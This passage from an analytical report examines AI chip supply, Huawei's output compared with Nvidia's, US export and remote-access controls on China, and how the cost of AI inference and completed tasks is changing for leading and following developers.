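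Song added that other companies should treat the figure as an upper benchmark, because DeepSeek probably gets its cards more cheaply, and that training large models still requires leading foreign chips. Song put the inference margins of two Chinese rivals, Z.ai and MiniMax, at about 30 per cent. World Journal's *中國算力助攻 AI大模型獲利爆發*, citing The Information, puts DeepSeek's gross margin from January to July 2026 at 44.6 per cent. That margin covers the whole company in a period before the 950DT was in wide use, so it doesn't contradict Song, but it is a better guide to what DeepSeek has earned.

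A high margin also doesn't show that the Ascend is as cheap to use as Blackwell. If a Blackwell card cost twice as much per hour to run as an Ascend, about $7, its margin at DeepSeek's prices would be 85 per cent. Both operators would do well at those prices. If competition then cut prices by four fifths, the Ascend operator would only break even, while the Blackwell operator would still take in $9.50 an hour and have $2.50 left after costs. Older chips are competitive as long as prices stay well above the cost of computation, but their owners would be the first to lose money in a price war.

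An actor that runs models for its own use doesn't have to match competitors' prices. If human review costs $5 per result, as in the worked example, doubling the cost of computation would add only about 3 per cent to the cost of a completed task. For a company that tests its results automatically, the cost per task would nearly double.

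## Whether money can buy enough chips to train at the frontier

DeepSeek's figures for the Ascend 950DT describe cards it already has. A developer that wants to train a frontier model on such cards must first get hundreds of thousands of them. It can buy that many only if chipmakers produce more when buyers offer higher prices, or if it can outbid other buyers for the existing supply.

### What a higher price does when supply is fixed

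Economists measure the response of output to price as the elasticity of supply, ε. In the simplest model, if chipmakers produce Q₀ chips at a price of P₀, then at a price of P they produce

Q = Q₀ × (P/P₀)^ε.

If the price elasticity of chip supply is 1, doubling the price doubles output. If it is 0.1, doubling the price raises output by only 7 per cent, and buyers would have to pay about a thousand times the old price to double output. If it is zero, paying more does not increase output at all.

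When chips are scarce, one buyer can still outbid another, but a higher price only reallocates the existing supply. The average cost per task is then a poor guide to who can get chips.

In the worked example, an old chip cost $15,000 and a completed task cost $10.55, with $5 of checking per attempt. Suppose that factories make 100,000 of these chips a year and that buyers want 150,000 at that price. If the price has to rise to $50,000 to cut demand by a third, a completed task costs $11.69, only 11 per cent more. That small increase doesn't show that supply was 50,000 chips short of what buyers wanted at the original price.

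A government can also limit by law how many chips another country's buyers receive. Under the January 2026 rule that reopened sales of the H200, licensed shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number of the same chip shipped to customers in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). A Chinese company cannot raise this cap by paying more, and the cap stops growing once American customers switch to a newer chip.

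### How much Huawei can make

Chinese buyers who can't get Nvidia's chips depend mostly on Huawei. Epoch AI (September 2026) estimated Huawei's total output of computing power, measured in Nvidia H100s, by multiplying the number of chips by the performance of each. The averages in the table are Epoch's totals divided by the number of chips.

| Output in 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
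| Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 3.9 times |
| Average performance per chip, in H100s | 0.59 | 3.9 | 6.6 times |
| Total, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much computing power as Huawei. Even at the end of its confidence intervals most favourable to Huawei, Huawei produces only 6 per cent as much as Nvidia. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80 per cent of Chinese production, so adding the other Chinese designers would bring the Chinese total to the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. IFP's earlier projection for 2026 implied a gap of about 41 times between all American and all Chinese designers.

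These figures are theoretical, and Epoch AI thinks Huawei's less mature software makes the gap wider in practice. DeepSeek's measurements suggest that good software can narrow it, at least for running models.

Huawei's total output is still large enough for some frontier training. A cluster of 100,000 average Nvidia chips from 2026 has the computing power of 390,000 H100s. Matching it on paper would take about 660,000 average Ascends, or 44 per cent of Huawei's output for the year. At $20,000 each, Epoch AI's assumed price for the 950DT, the Ascends would cost about $13 billion, compared with $4 billion for the Nvidia chips at $40,000 each. At Huawei's September quote of $37,300, the Ascends would cost about $25 billion.

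China's government could pay either amount. It could also get the chips by taking them from other customers, but Huawei's whole output would fill only two such clusters, leaving few chips for experiments or for serving models to the public. So a fixed supply limits how many Chinese developers can train at the frontier before it stops all of them.

### Memory, yield and the controls on both

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is what holds Huawei back most in 2026. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, had already named it as the bottleneck a year earlier. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's production shows how the company has tried to get round the shortage:

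| Chip | Source of its memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower, more plentiful memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of HBM before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. If Huawei then used only Chinese HBM, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even spending a very large sum on smuggled HBM would leave Huawei far behind Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, the memory would cost over $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers smuggling on that scale implausible, and its estimates of current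 smuggling are also speculative.

The next difficulty is yield, the share of chips that come out of the factory working. Defects land on a silicon wafer more or less at random, so a larger die, the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, is more likely to have one. If there are D defects per square millimetre and the die has an area of A, the yield is

Y = e^(−D × A).

Epoch AI assumes a yield of 70 per cent for one of Huawei's smartphone dies, a 137-square-millimetre chip, which implies about 0.0026 defects per square millimetre. At the same defect rate, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work, and Nvidia's Blackwell contains two dies of roughly that size. This estimate depends on the assumed yield, and real output may be better because a manufacturer can often sell a large die with its faulty parts switched off.

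Huawei seems to have designed the Ascend 950 with yield in mind. Each of its two main dies measures about 400 square millimetres, down from 665 in the 910C. By the formula, this raises the yield from 18 to 35 per cent, and a wafer gives more than three times as many good dies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* notes that Huawei's roadmap made its 2026 chip less powerful than the previous one, which the smaller dies could explain.

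A rich buyer could pay for the wasted silicon, but SMIC, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei relies on, would still lose the machine time spent making it. Export controls keep SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to print fine circuits in several passes on older ones, which slows production and raises costs. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

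The controls therefore restrict both factors that Epoch AI multiplies. Limits on memory and lithography reduce the number of chips, and the lithography limits also reduce each chip's performance. The controls restrict much less of the equipment for joining finished dies. Besi, a leading maker of machines that bond dies together, made about 27 per cent of its sales in China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent in the last quarter. Epoch AI calls this a noisy signal, but one would expect such a rise if Chinese companies can buy more where sales are unrestricted.

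### What more time can buy

Supply is much less fixed over several years, because high demand and state money can evidently add capacity. CXMT was using 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects it to use 100,000 a month in 2028. Geopolitechs cites a Financial Times report that Huawei was building three chip factories, which together could make more than SMIC's comparable lines did at the time.

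Nvidia keeps improving too. Epoch AI splits its lead over a Huawei limited to Chinese HBM into two parts, how much usable memory each company has and how much computing power it gets from each gigabyte:

- 2026: 73 × 2.7 = about 200
- 2028: 11 × 9.1 = about 100

The memory gap shrinks to less than a sixth of its size, but the total gap only halves, because Nvidia's chips improve faster than Huawei's. Huawei plans to catch up by stacking one layer of circuits on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This would fit more transistors into the same footprint, but it will not reach Huawei's Ascend chips until 2030. Nvidia expects to stack more advanced circuits from 2028.

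In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary of the same analysis, Somala and Bye (2026) conclude that Huawei will probably stay around four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total output until 2030. They reached this conclusion after Huawei had brought its plans forward and set a target of seven times the performance within two generations.

In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI projects that Huawei will make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. That is 14 to 20 times its 2026 output, and between half and four fifths of Nvidia's 2026 output. Under those assumptions, a rich Chinese developer could eventually buy enough domestic chips for a training run of 2026 size, but by then its competitors would have had four more years of Nvidia's chips.

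### The remote-access rule as a test

Chinese developers couldn't lawfully buy Nvidia's best chips, but it appeared that they could also spend their money on renting time on them abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips (*BIS Buys a New Toaster*, The National Law Review, 2026). In November 2026 the American government moved to stop these rentals. The result is a useful test of whether cost determines who can field advanced AI, because the customers had the money and the data-centre operators wanted their business.

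BIS (2026) announced the rule on 15 November and said it would keep companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The rule still allows some renting. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will serve a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, the performance score BIS uses for single chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 750 H100s.

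The rule took effect on 19 November and closes several obvious loopholes. It covers access through an intermediary, and chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to such companies, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers also need a licence when someone else uses the rented chips to train models for these companies. Shipments of advanced chips to the four Southeast Asian countries and Brazil now need licences, with exceptions for American companies.

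The threshold restricts frontier training far more than it restricts smaller projects. With 750 chips, a developer could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months, but a cluster of 100,000 chips exceeds the threshold more than a hundredfold. BIS counts linked data centres as one, so a company that only wanted to run models might rent 750 H100s in each of several unconnected centres, if BIS accepted the arrangement. Unconnected centres would be of little use for training.

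Chinese companies reacted quickly. Tencent had planned to spend at least $4.2 billion on Nvidia chips in 2027 and is considering moving up to half of its Nvidia budget to Chinese suppliers, according to a Reuters report relayed by Hindustan Times (2026). Mint (2026) reports that the whole $4.2 billion could move, but that is closer to what Tencent would do if it lost access to Nvidia entirely. Alibaba and ByteDance are also moving part of their budgets, though none of the three companies has settled on an amount.

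Chinese AI companies may not find enough chips to buy. Half of $4.2 billion would pay for about 105,000 Ascend 950DTs at $20,000 each, or 56,000 at the September quote, which is between a sixth and a third of Huawei's estimated output of this card in 2026. Tencent would buy fewer than this because its budget also covers rentals and other hardware. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000. American policy has increased the demand for Chinese chips while reducing the supply. TSMC has suspended some advanced orders from Chinese designers after changes in American rules, and SMIC has had trouble expanding.

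Reuters' sources expect AI investment by Chinese cloud providers to slow, and one expects Tencent's total spending to fall in 2027. Alibaba's chief executive said the company might lower its long-term target of 20 gigawatts of data centres. This fits a shortage, since companies can't spend money on chips that nobody can deliver. If Chinese chips were only more expensive, companies might spend more to get the same computing power. But the slowdown would also fit a decision that Chinese chips are poor value at their current price, in which case cost would still be the constraint.

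Moonshot is more exposed than these giants because it rents the computing power for its training and prefers foreign providers. Its major releases usually come six months apart. An unnamed source told The Business Times that the company expects this gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas access, and that capacity in China could not make up the difference. Moonshot also reportedly gave up a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. It has been looking for capacity in Europe, but the rule covers data centres everywhere, so a large contract there would also need a licence.

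### How much the first weeks can show

The delay to Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is weak evidence of the rule's effect, because safeguards against distillation had already delayed the model. One source forecasts that the rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot's warning is also a forecast, and it depends on a complete loss of overseas access that had not happened by early December. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Companies also have a reason to stress the damage, because BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January. Tencent's president said the restrictions set "everyone back in China", and he may well be right, but he would probably say this even if it weren't true.

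The rule may change. Like the June order to Anthropic, it departs from BIS's earlier advice on remote use, and WilmerHale points out that BIS had supported a bill to give the agency this power. A company that loses business because of the rule could cite this history in court.

Moonshot's abandoned contract is better evidence than its forecast, because the company gave up chips it had been ready to pay for. Nvidia also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. So money has already failed to buy some chips, but it is still unclear whether it will also fail to buy a frontier model on time. Moonshot released models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so the next, Kimi K4, would normally be due around January 2027, but the source expects it around the middle of that year. A January release would count against the strong reading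 of the warning, though Moonshot could have done most of the training before the rule.

### Why training is harder to move to weaker chips

If developers could train just as well on enough Chinese chips, being refused Nvidia's would only raise their costs. DeepSeek's data show that running models on Chinese chips is already practical. Training on them is harder, for three reasons.

Training depends mostly on arithmetic, as reading a prompt does, so fast memory can't make up for slow calculation. DeepSeek's Ascend chips generated text 42 per cent as fast as Blackwell cards, but an average Ascend does only about a seventh as much arithmetic as an average Nvidia chip of 2026.

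Communication between the chips can also take longer as the cluster grows. In an invented example, each training step on an Nvidia cluster takes 9 seconds of calculation and 1 second of waiting for data. With 6.6 times as many Ascends, the calculation still takes 9 seconds, but the larger network might raise the waiting time to 3. To keep the step at 10 seconds, the developer would have to cut the calculation to 7, which takes 29 per cent more chips, about 850,000 instead of 660,000. If the waiting time reached 10 seconds, no number of chips would be enough. Developers can overlap much of the waiting with calculation, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

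Huawei is responding by connecting more chips directly. Its planned SuperPoD would connect 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. Any chip in the Nvidia rack can send data to any other at full speed, but in the SuperPoD, data for a distant chip has to pass through shared links that may be congested. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, but Huawei has not published measurements of the SuperPoD's performance under load.

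Larger clusters also break down more often. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 chips has a failure about every 26 minutes, and one of 660,000 has a failure about every 4 minutes. A failure during training can halt the whole run until the operator replaces the chip and reloads the last saved state, whereas a failure while running a finished model stops only the copy that uses that chip.

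Weak chips can train a leading model. Google trained Gemini 2.5 on its TPU v5p chips, each only about half as fast as an H100, according to a comment in the forum discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*. An Ascend 950 is about as fast as a TPU v5p. The commenter thinks China has enough researchers, could quickly pay for and build large training systems, and lacks only the chips. But Google also had networks and software made for its own chips.

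DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers present, so it went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI nevertheless argues in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese developers can train on domestic chips at a higher cost when they can't get Western ones. Moonshot plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their chips. If the higher cost turns out to be the only obstacle to using domestic chips, the cost view is right about the technology, but getting enough chips remains the problem.

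Huawei might ease the memory shortage by using the 950PR, which has no HBM, for the long first phase of training. That phase mostly needs arithmetic, and half of Huawei's chips in 2026 are of this type. However, developers now do much of the later training by having a model attempt many tasks and rewarding the successes. The model has to write text in each attempt, and that needs fast memory.

### Electricity

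Unlike with imported chips, a country can add to its electricity supply without asking a foreign seller. Weaker chips need more electricity to do the same work. A cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips draws 130 to 180 megawatts, and matching it would take 660,000 Ascend chips. If each Ascend and its equipment drew as much power as an Nvidia chip and its equipment, the Ascend cluster would need about 1 gigawatt. At $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, a year of electricity would cost about $700 million, compared with roughly $100 million for the Nvidia cluster. The difference is small compared with a chip bill of at least $13 billion.

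Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, so a country that stays several years behind in chips will need much more power for the same work. China's fast-growing power supply, which lets it connect more chips, may therefore become a bigger advantage.

China's plans for data centres far exceed its supply of chips. At 1.8 kilowatts per chip, Alibaba's target of 20 gigawatts would be enough for about 11 million chips, more than seven times Huawei's entire output in 2026. The comparison is rough, because the target is a long-term one and some of the power would go to other computing. Still, filling even half of that capacity would take several years of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate, with nothing left for Tencent, ByteDance or DeepSeek.

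## What completed tasks cost, and how that is changing

The number of chips an actor needs also depends on how much computation each task takes, which has been falling for a given level of performance. In recent years, list prices per token have hardly changed, while fixed capabilities have become much cheaper and tasks at the frontier have become more expensive.

Token prices alone can mislead, because the price per token can rise while the cost of completing a task falls. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 matched that score with about 5 million. The cost of reaching that score fell about threefold while the number of tokens fell by a factor of 8.6, so each token from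 the newer model must have cost almost three times as much.

### Price per token

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) combines 21,024 list prices with benchmark scores to measure token prices from January 2025 to July 2026. An index that tracked the price of each model already on sale fell by only 7 per cent a year. This kind of index can't capture the gain when providers release a better model at a similar price, which they mostly do instead of changing the price of an existing one.

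Zhu therefore also ran a regression of the form

log price = α + β × capability + δ,

where δ takes a separate value for each month and tracks the price of a model of constant capability. This quality-adjusted price fell by about 40 per cent a year, with a 95 per cent range of 10 to 59 per cent. The average list price rose slightly over the same period, so the whole fall came from better models.

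The estimate depends on how Zhu measures capability. Ten older benchmarks link the scores of early and recent models, and there are signs that some models may have been trained on the questions in six of them. Removing those six hardly changes the ranking of the models, but it changes the estimated gaps in capability between them, which the regression uses. The central estimate ranges from 29 to 59 per cent a year, depending on the benchmarks and the statistical method.

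The decline was also uneven. Half of it came in February and September 2025, when cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index didn't fall. In May, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicted that a shortage of computing power would raise the price of access to frontier models and push everyday users towards smaller ones. The pause fits that prediction, but it could also mean that few cheap, capable models came out in those months. Large customers may also have received discounts that list prices don't show.

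### Cost of a fixed capability

A token price leaves out how many tokens a task takes. Gundlach, who led the study of algorithmic progress in training, also led one that counts them. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, multiplied each model's token prices by the tokens it used on a benchmark, for prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They then fitted

log(cost of the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t,

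where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. At a constant score, the cost is multiplied by e^β₂ each year. The main results cover only efficient models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

| Benchmark | Times cheaper per year, efficient models | 90 per cent range | Times cheaper per year, all models |
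|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 5.3 | 2.4–11.5 | 3.8 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3–25.9 | 7.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 | 0.7–32.2 | 1.6 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise this as a 5- to 10-fold fall in cost each year. The software result is very uncertain because it rests on 13 data points and its range includes a rise in cost. The rate also varied with performance. On the science questions, the highest level of performance became about 31 times cheaper each year, and the lowest only 1.7 times cheaper.

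Other estimates are mostly similar or higher. Gundlach and colleagues report that the cost-of-pass Erol and colleagues calculated fell by factors of 24.5 and 3.2 a year on two sets of mathematics problems. According to Zhu, Emberson and Roodman of Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach each level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, and found that the cost has fallen by a factor of about 13 a year since 2023.

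The highest estimates are less reliable. A LessWrong post, *Inference costs for hard coding tasks*, finds that the cost for one coding benchmark halves every 2.4, 1.4 or 1.0 months, depending only on how its author fitted the line. That is a yearly fall of about 31-fold, 365-fold or over 3,000-fold. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the price per token at equal performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year. Epoch AI now considers that study poor evidence for this purpose because it doesn't account for reasoning models, which write many more tokens. A fall of five to ten times a year is the safest estimate, and 13 times is plausible.

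Even that rate may overstate how fast the cost of ordinary work is falling. Many cheap models are made by distillation, and such models tend to do better on benchmarks than on unfamiliar tasks. Models below a certain size also probably can't be good general agents, however well their developers train them.

Zhu tried to measure the price of a completed task directly but could not tell whether it was rising or falling. Three versions of Zhu's index, covering different months, gave a rise of 36 per cent a year, a rise of 120 per cent and a fall of 38 per cent, and all three were statistically compatible with no change. Zhu had only one count of the tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and had to apply it to every earlier month. An earlier version of the paper included a result per task, which Zhu has withdrawn. This doesn't contradict Emberson and Roodman, because Zhu's data cover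 only 14 of the 87 models that set the record low costs in their study.

These estimates exclude the cost of having people check the results. In the worked example, if checking were free, a tenfold fall in the cost of computation would cut the cost of a completed task on the new chip from $0.35 to about $0.04. If each check cost $5, the same fall would cut it only from $10.35 to $10.04.

### Cost of a task at the frontier

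While fixed capabilities were getting cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that running the best available model on the same benchmarks became 3 to 18 times more expensive each year. Both can be true because the best models are larger and write longer chains of reasoning, so they use more computation. If computation becomes ten times cheaper but the next improvement needs a hundred times as much of it, the new best result costs ten times as much as the last one. At these rates, a frontier result that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 in a year, and the new best result would cost $300 to $1,800.

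The range of 3 to 18 is rough, since only a handful of models set a record on each benchmark. It is also unclear how much of the progress came from higher spending. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast efficient models improved, with and without holding the cost of running the benchmark constant. Holding it constant cut the rate of improvement by about half on the science questions, but by only 15 to 20 per cent on software repairs and competition mathematics. They suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's successful attempts, may have improved those last two skills without directly making each answer more expensive.

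### What an hour of an agent's work costs

The benchmarks above consist mostly of short questions. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), looked at agents that carry out longer software tasks. He used data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR summarises a model's ability as its 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, so a model with a two-hour horizon may itself finish in minutes. Ord calculated

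hourly cost = cost of the model's attempt / hours the task takes a person.

METR published a chart of how each model's horizon, the length of task it can complete, grows with spending on tokens. At first, the horizon grows proportionally faster than spending. The hourly cost is lowest where 1 per cent more spending lengthens the horizon by exactly 1 per cent, and it rises beyond that point. Growth in the horizon eventually plateaus. Ord put the start of the plateau, rather arbitrarily, where it takes 10 per cent more spending to lengthen the horizon by 1 per cent. Human engineers have no such plateau, and on METR's chart they cost about $120 an hour at best.

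| Model | Hourly cost on easier tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its cheapest point | $13 where its plateau begins |
| GPT-5 | $13 for 45-minute tasks | $120 for two-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its cheapest point | $350 for 1.5-hour tasks |

For GPT-5, an attempt at a 45-minute task costs about $10 and an attempt at a two-hour task costs $240, so cost rises much faster than task length.

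These are costs per attempt. If half of the attempts fail, a completed task costs at least twice as much, which brings GPT-5 to $240 an hour on two-hour tasks and o3 to $700 an hour at its limit. But Ord suspects that METR's figures for OpenAI's models were several times too high, because METR estimated them from the price of an older model. Grok 4's figures don't have this problem, and even near its limit an attempt cost about a ninth of the human rate.

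Ord found a weak correlation between a model's time horizon and its hourly cost. He calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising, and expects practical use of agents to fall further behind METR's headline trend.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to a related argument on the grounds that models use more computation per task partly because they now take on larger tasks, as a person would charge more for a longer job. This is different from spending more on the same task. Redwood thinks most recent progress probably didn't come from unsustainable increases in spending. The distinction weakens any argument based on the total cost of a task, but it doesn't refute Ord's hourly figures, which are already adjusted for task size.

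A stronger objection, from Epoch AI, is that every model Ord considered was among the best when it came out. He measures what a record-setting model costs at the limit of its ability. Epoch AI instead fixes the level of ability and measures the cost of the cheapest model that reaches it. By that measure, costs fall quickly after a record is set.

Both can be right, because Ord measures the cost of a capability when it first appears and Epoch AI measures how that cost changes afterwards. If an agent starts out k times as expensive as a person and its cost falls by a factor of f each year, it matches the human cost after ln k / ln f years. At $700 an hour, o3 was 5.8 times as expensive as a person, so if its cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, it would match the human cost in 9 to 13 months.

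The wait will get longer, as Ord expects, only if each new generation of agents starts out more expensive per human hour than the last. If the starting cost tripled every year (a rate invented for illustration) and costs then fell fivefold a year, the wait would grow by about eight months each year. If the starting cost stayed the same, the wait would too. Ord's data can't show whether starting costs are rising, because he compared hourly cost with the length of the horizon, not with the release date. He lists a chart of hourly cost against release date as future work.

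### What more spending buys

A mathematics benchmark released in September 2026 shows more clearly what money can buy from a frontier model. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester selected its 68 open problems, all posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for their interest and difficulty. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check proofs. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours.

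Four of the models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, solved no problems. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, one for $218 and the other for $247. Its whole run cost roughly $20,000 because nearly every failed attempt used its full budget. Including failures, it therefore cost about $10,000 per solved problem.

Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, with larger budgets and varying set-ups. Counting all attempts, it solved five problems:

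| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47–271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154–249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the last three problems cost more than $300, so the model could not have solved them within the original limit. But the higher spending brought the total bill to over $220,000, about eleven times as much as before, for two and a half times as many solved problems. The three extra problems cost about $65,000 each, although some of that money went on solving the first two again.

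GPT-6 Astra failed in all 172 attempts at the other problems, and more attempts would not necessarily solve them. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance of 172 failures in a row would be only about one in thirty. The model's average chance of success was therefore probably below 2 per cent, which would mean more than fifty attempts per solution on average. On some problems the chance may have been zero.

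The Lean requirement makes checking almost free but adds to the cost of each attempt. For an earlier Erdős problem, an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result the proof relied on. A mathematician willing to read an ordinary proof might therefore pay less for one, but would have to spend time checking it.

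A better model might help more than a larger budget. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs that month. However, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*, the paper that introduced the benchmark, that companies announcing solutions often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computation they used. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate the cost of a success.

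### How much of the fall comes from chips

According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 36 to 66 per cent. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

Better chips, better software and thinner profit margins multiply together, so the fair way to compare them is by their logarithms. If the total yearly fall in cost is a factor of F, then

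share due to chips = ln 1.49 / ln F.

This gives 25 per cent for a fivefold fall, 17 per cent for a tenfold fall and 16 per cent for Emberson and Roodman's 13-fold fall.

Gundlach and colleagues separate the effect of better software from that of shrinking margins by looking at open-weight models, because competition should keep their prices close to cost. Dividing the yearly fall in those prices by the yearly gain from chips gives the gain from software. If prices fell faster when closed models are included, the difference probably reflects shrinking margins. The table applies this method with Epoch AI's newer figure for chips.

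| Yearly factor | Science questions | Competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Total fall | 5.3 | 11.7 |
| Chips | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Software | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Margins and other causes | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Software accounts for about two thirds of the fall on the science questions and just under half on competition mathematics. Gundlach and colleagues reached almost the same software figure, about 3, using an older estimate for chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a wide range for the software figure on the science questions, from 1.5 to 6.8.

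Some of the software gain also depends on chips, because developers need them for the extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. They can train a small model for longer or distil a large one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that cutting the computation for running a model tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much computation in training.

The gain from chips may also have been larger than 49 per cent, because that figure covers only peak arithmetic and leaves out memory and the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6 times. If agent performance per dollar outpaced arithmetic per dollar by the same ratio, the yearly gain from chips would be about 2.6 times instead of 1.5, and the gain from software would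 shrink from 3.1 times to about 1.7. This estimate is rough because the figures cover different years.

An actor that had to keep its old chips would benefit only from the part of the decline that comes from software. If it could still obtain new models, its cost for a fixed capability would fall about threefold a year by the first calculation and a little less than twofold by the second.

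## Whether falling costs help followers or leaders more

Falling AI costs help the richest developers as well as followers. A follower can then afford what only the leader had a few years earlier, but the leader can spend as much as before and get something better. Whether the follower has narrowed the gap depends on how much better the leader's new model is and on what the follower wants a model for.

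### How capabilities spread while leaders stay ahead

In Pilz and colleagues' model, the same yearly progress in chips and algorithms produces both the access effect (a given performance costs less) and the performance effect (a given budget buys more). As long as everyone shares that progress, whenever it helps followers through the access effect, it also helps leaders through the performance effect.

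Suppose that in December 2026 a leader spends $1 billion on training its best model and a follower spends $10 million. Suppose also that a dollar buys four times as much effective computation each year, counting better chips and better algorithms together. All these numbers are invented, though the fourfold gain is close to a published estimate discussed below. The follower reaches today's frontier after

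ln(1,000/10) / ln 4 = 3.3 years,

or around April 2030. The table shows what each developer's computation would have cost in 2026, in millions of dollars.

| December | Follower | Leader with a constant budget | Leader whose budget grows 3.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 40 | 4,000 | 14,000 |
| 2028 | 160 | 16,000 | 196,000 |
| 2029 | 640 | 64,000 | 2,744,000 |
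| 2030 | 2,560 | 256,000 | 38,416,000 |

If the leader's budget stays constant, the leader keeps 100 times as much computation as the follower and stays 3.3 years ahead. If the leader's budget grows 3.5-fold a year, as frontier training budgets have since 2020, it has about 6,400 times as much computation as the follower by April 2030. The follower still reaches today's frontier on the same date, because that date depends only on the follower's budget and the yearly gain.

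Growth in the leader's budget also makes "lag" ambiguous. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level) from a forward-looking gap (how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level). In the example, if the leader's budget was already growing at that rate before 2026, the backward-looking gap is 21 months and the forward-looking gap is 40 months. Published lags are nearly always backward-looking, so they can make a follower seem closer than it is.

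The leader can't keep this up indefinitely. In April 2030 it would be spending about $64 billion on training one model, which it could afford only if its revenue had grown enough. But the example may overstate how well the follower does, because it assumes that everyone shares new methods. Pilz and colleagues point out that OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost no details of GPT-4 in 2023.

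### The argument that cheap models will catch up

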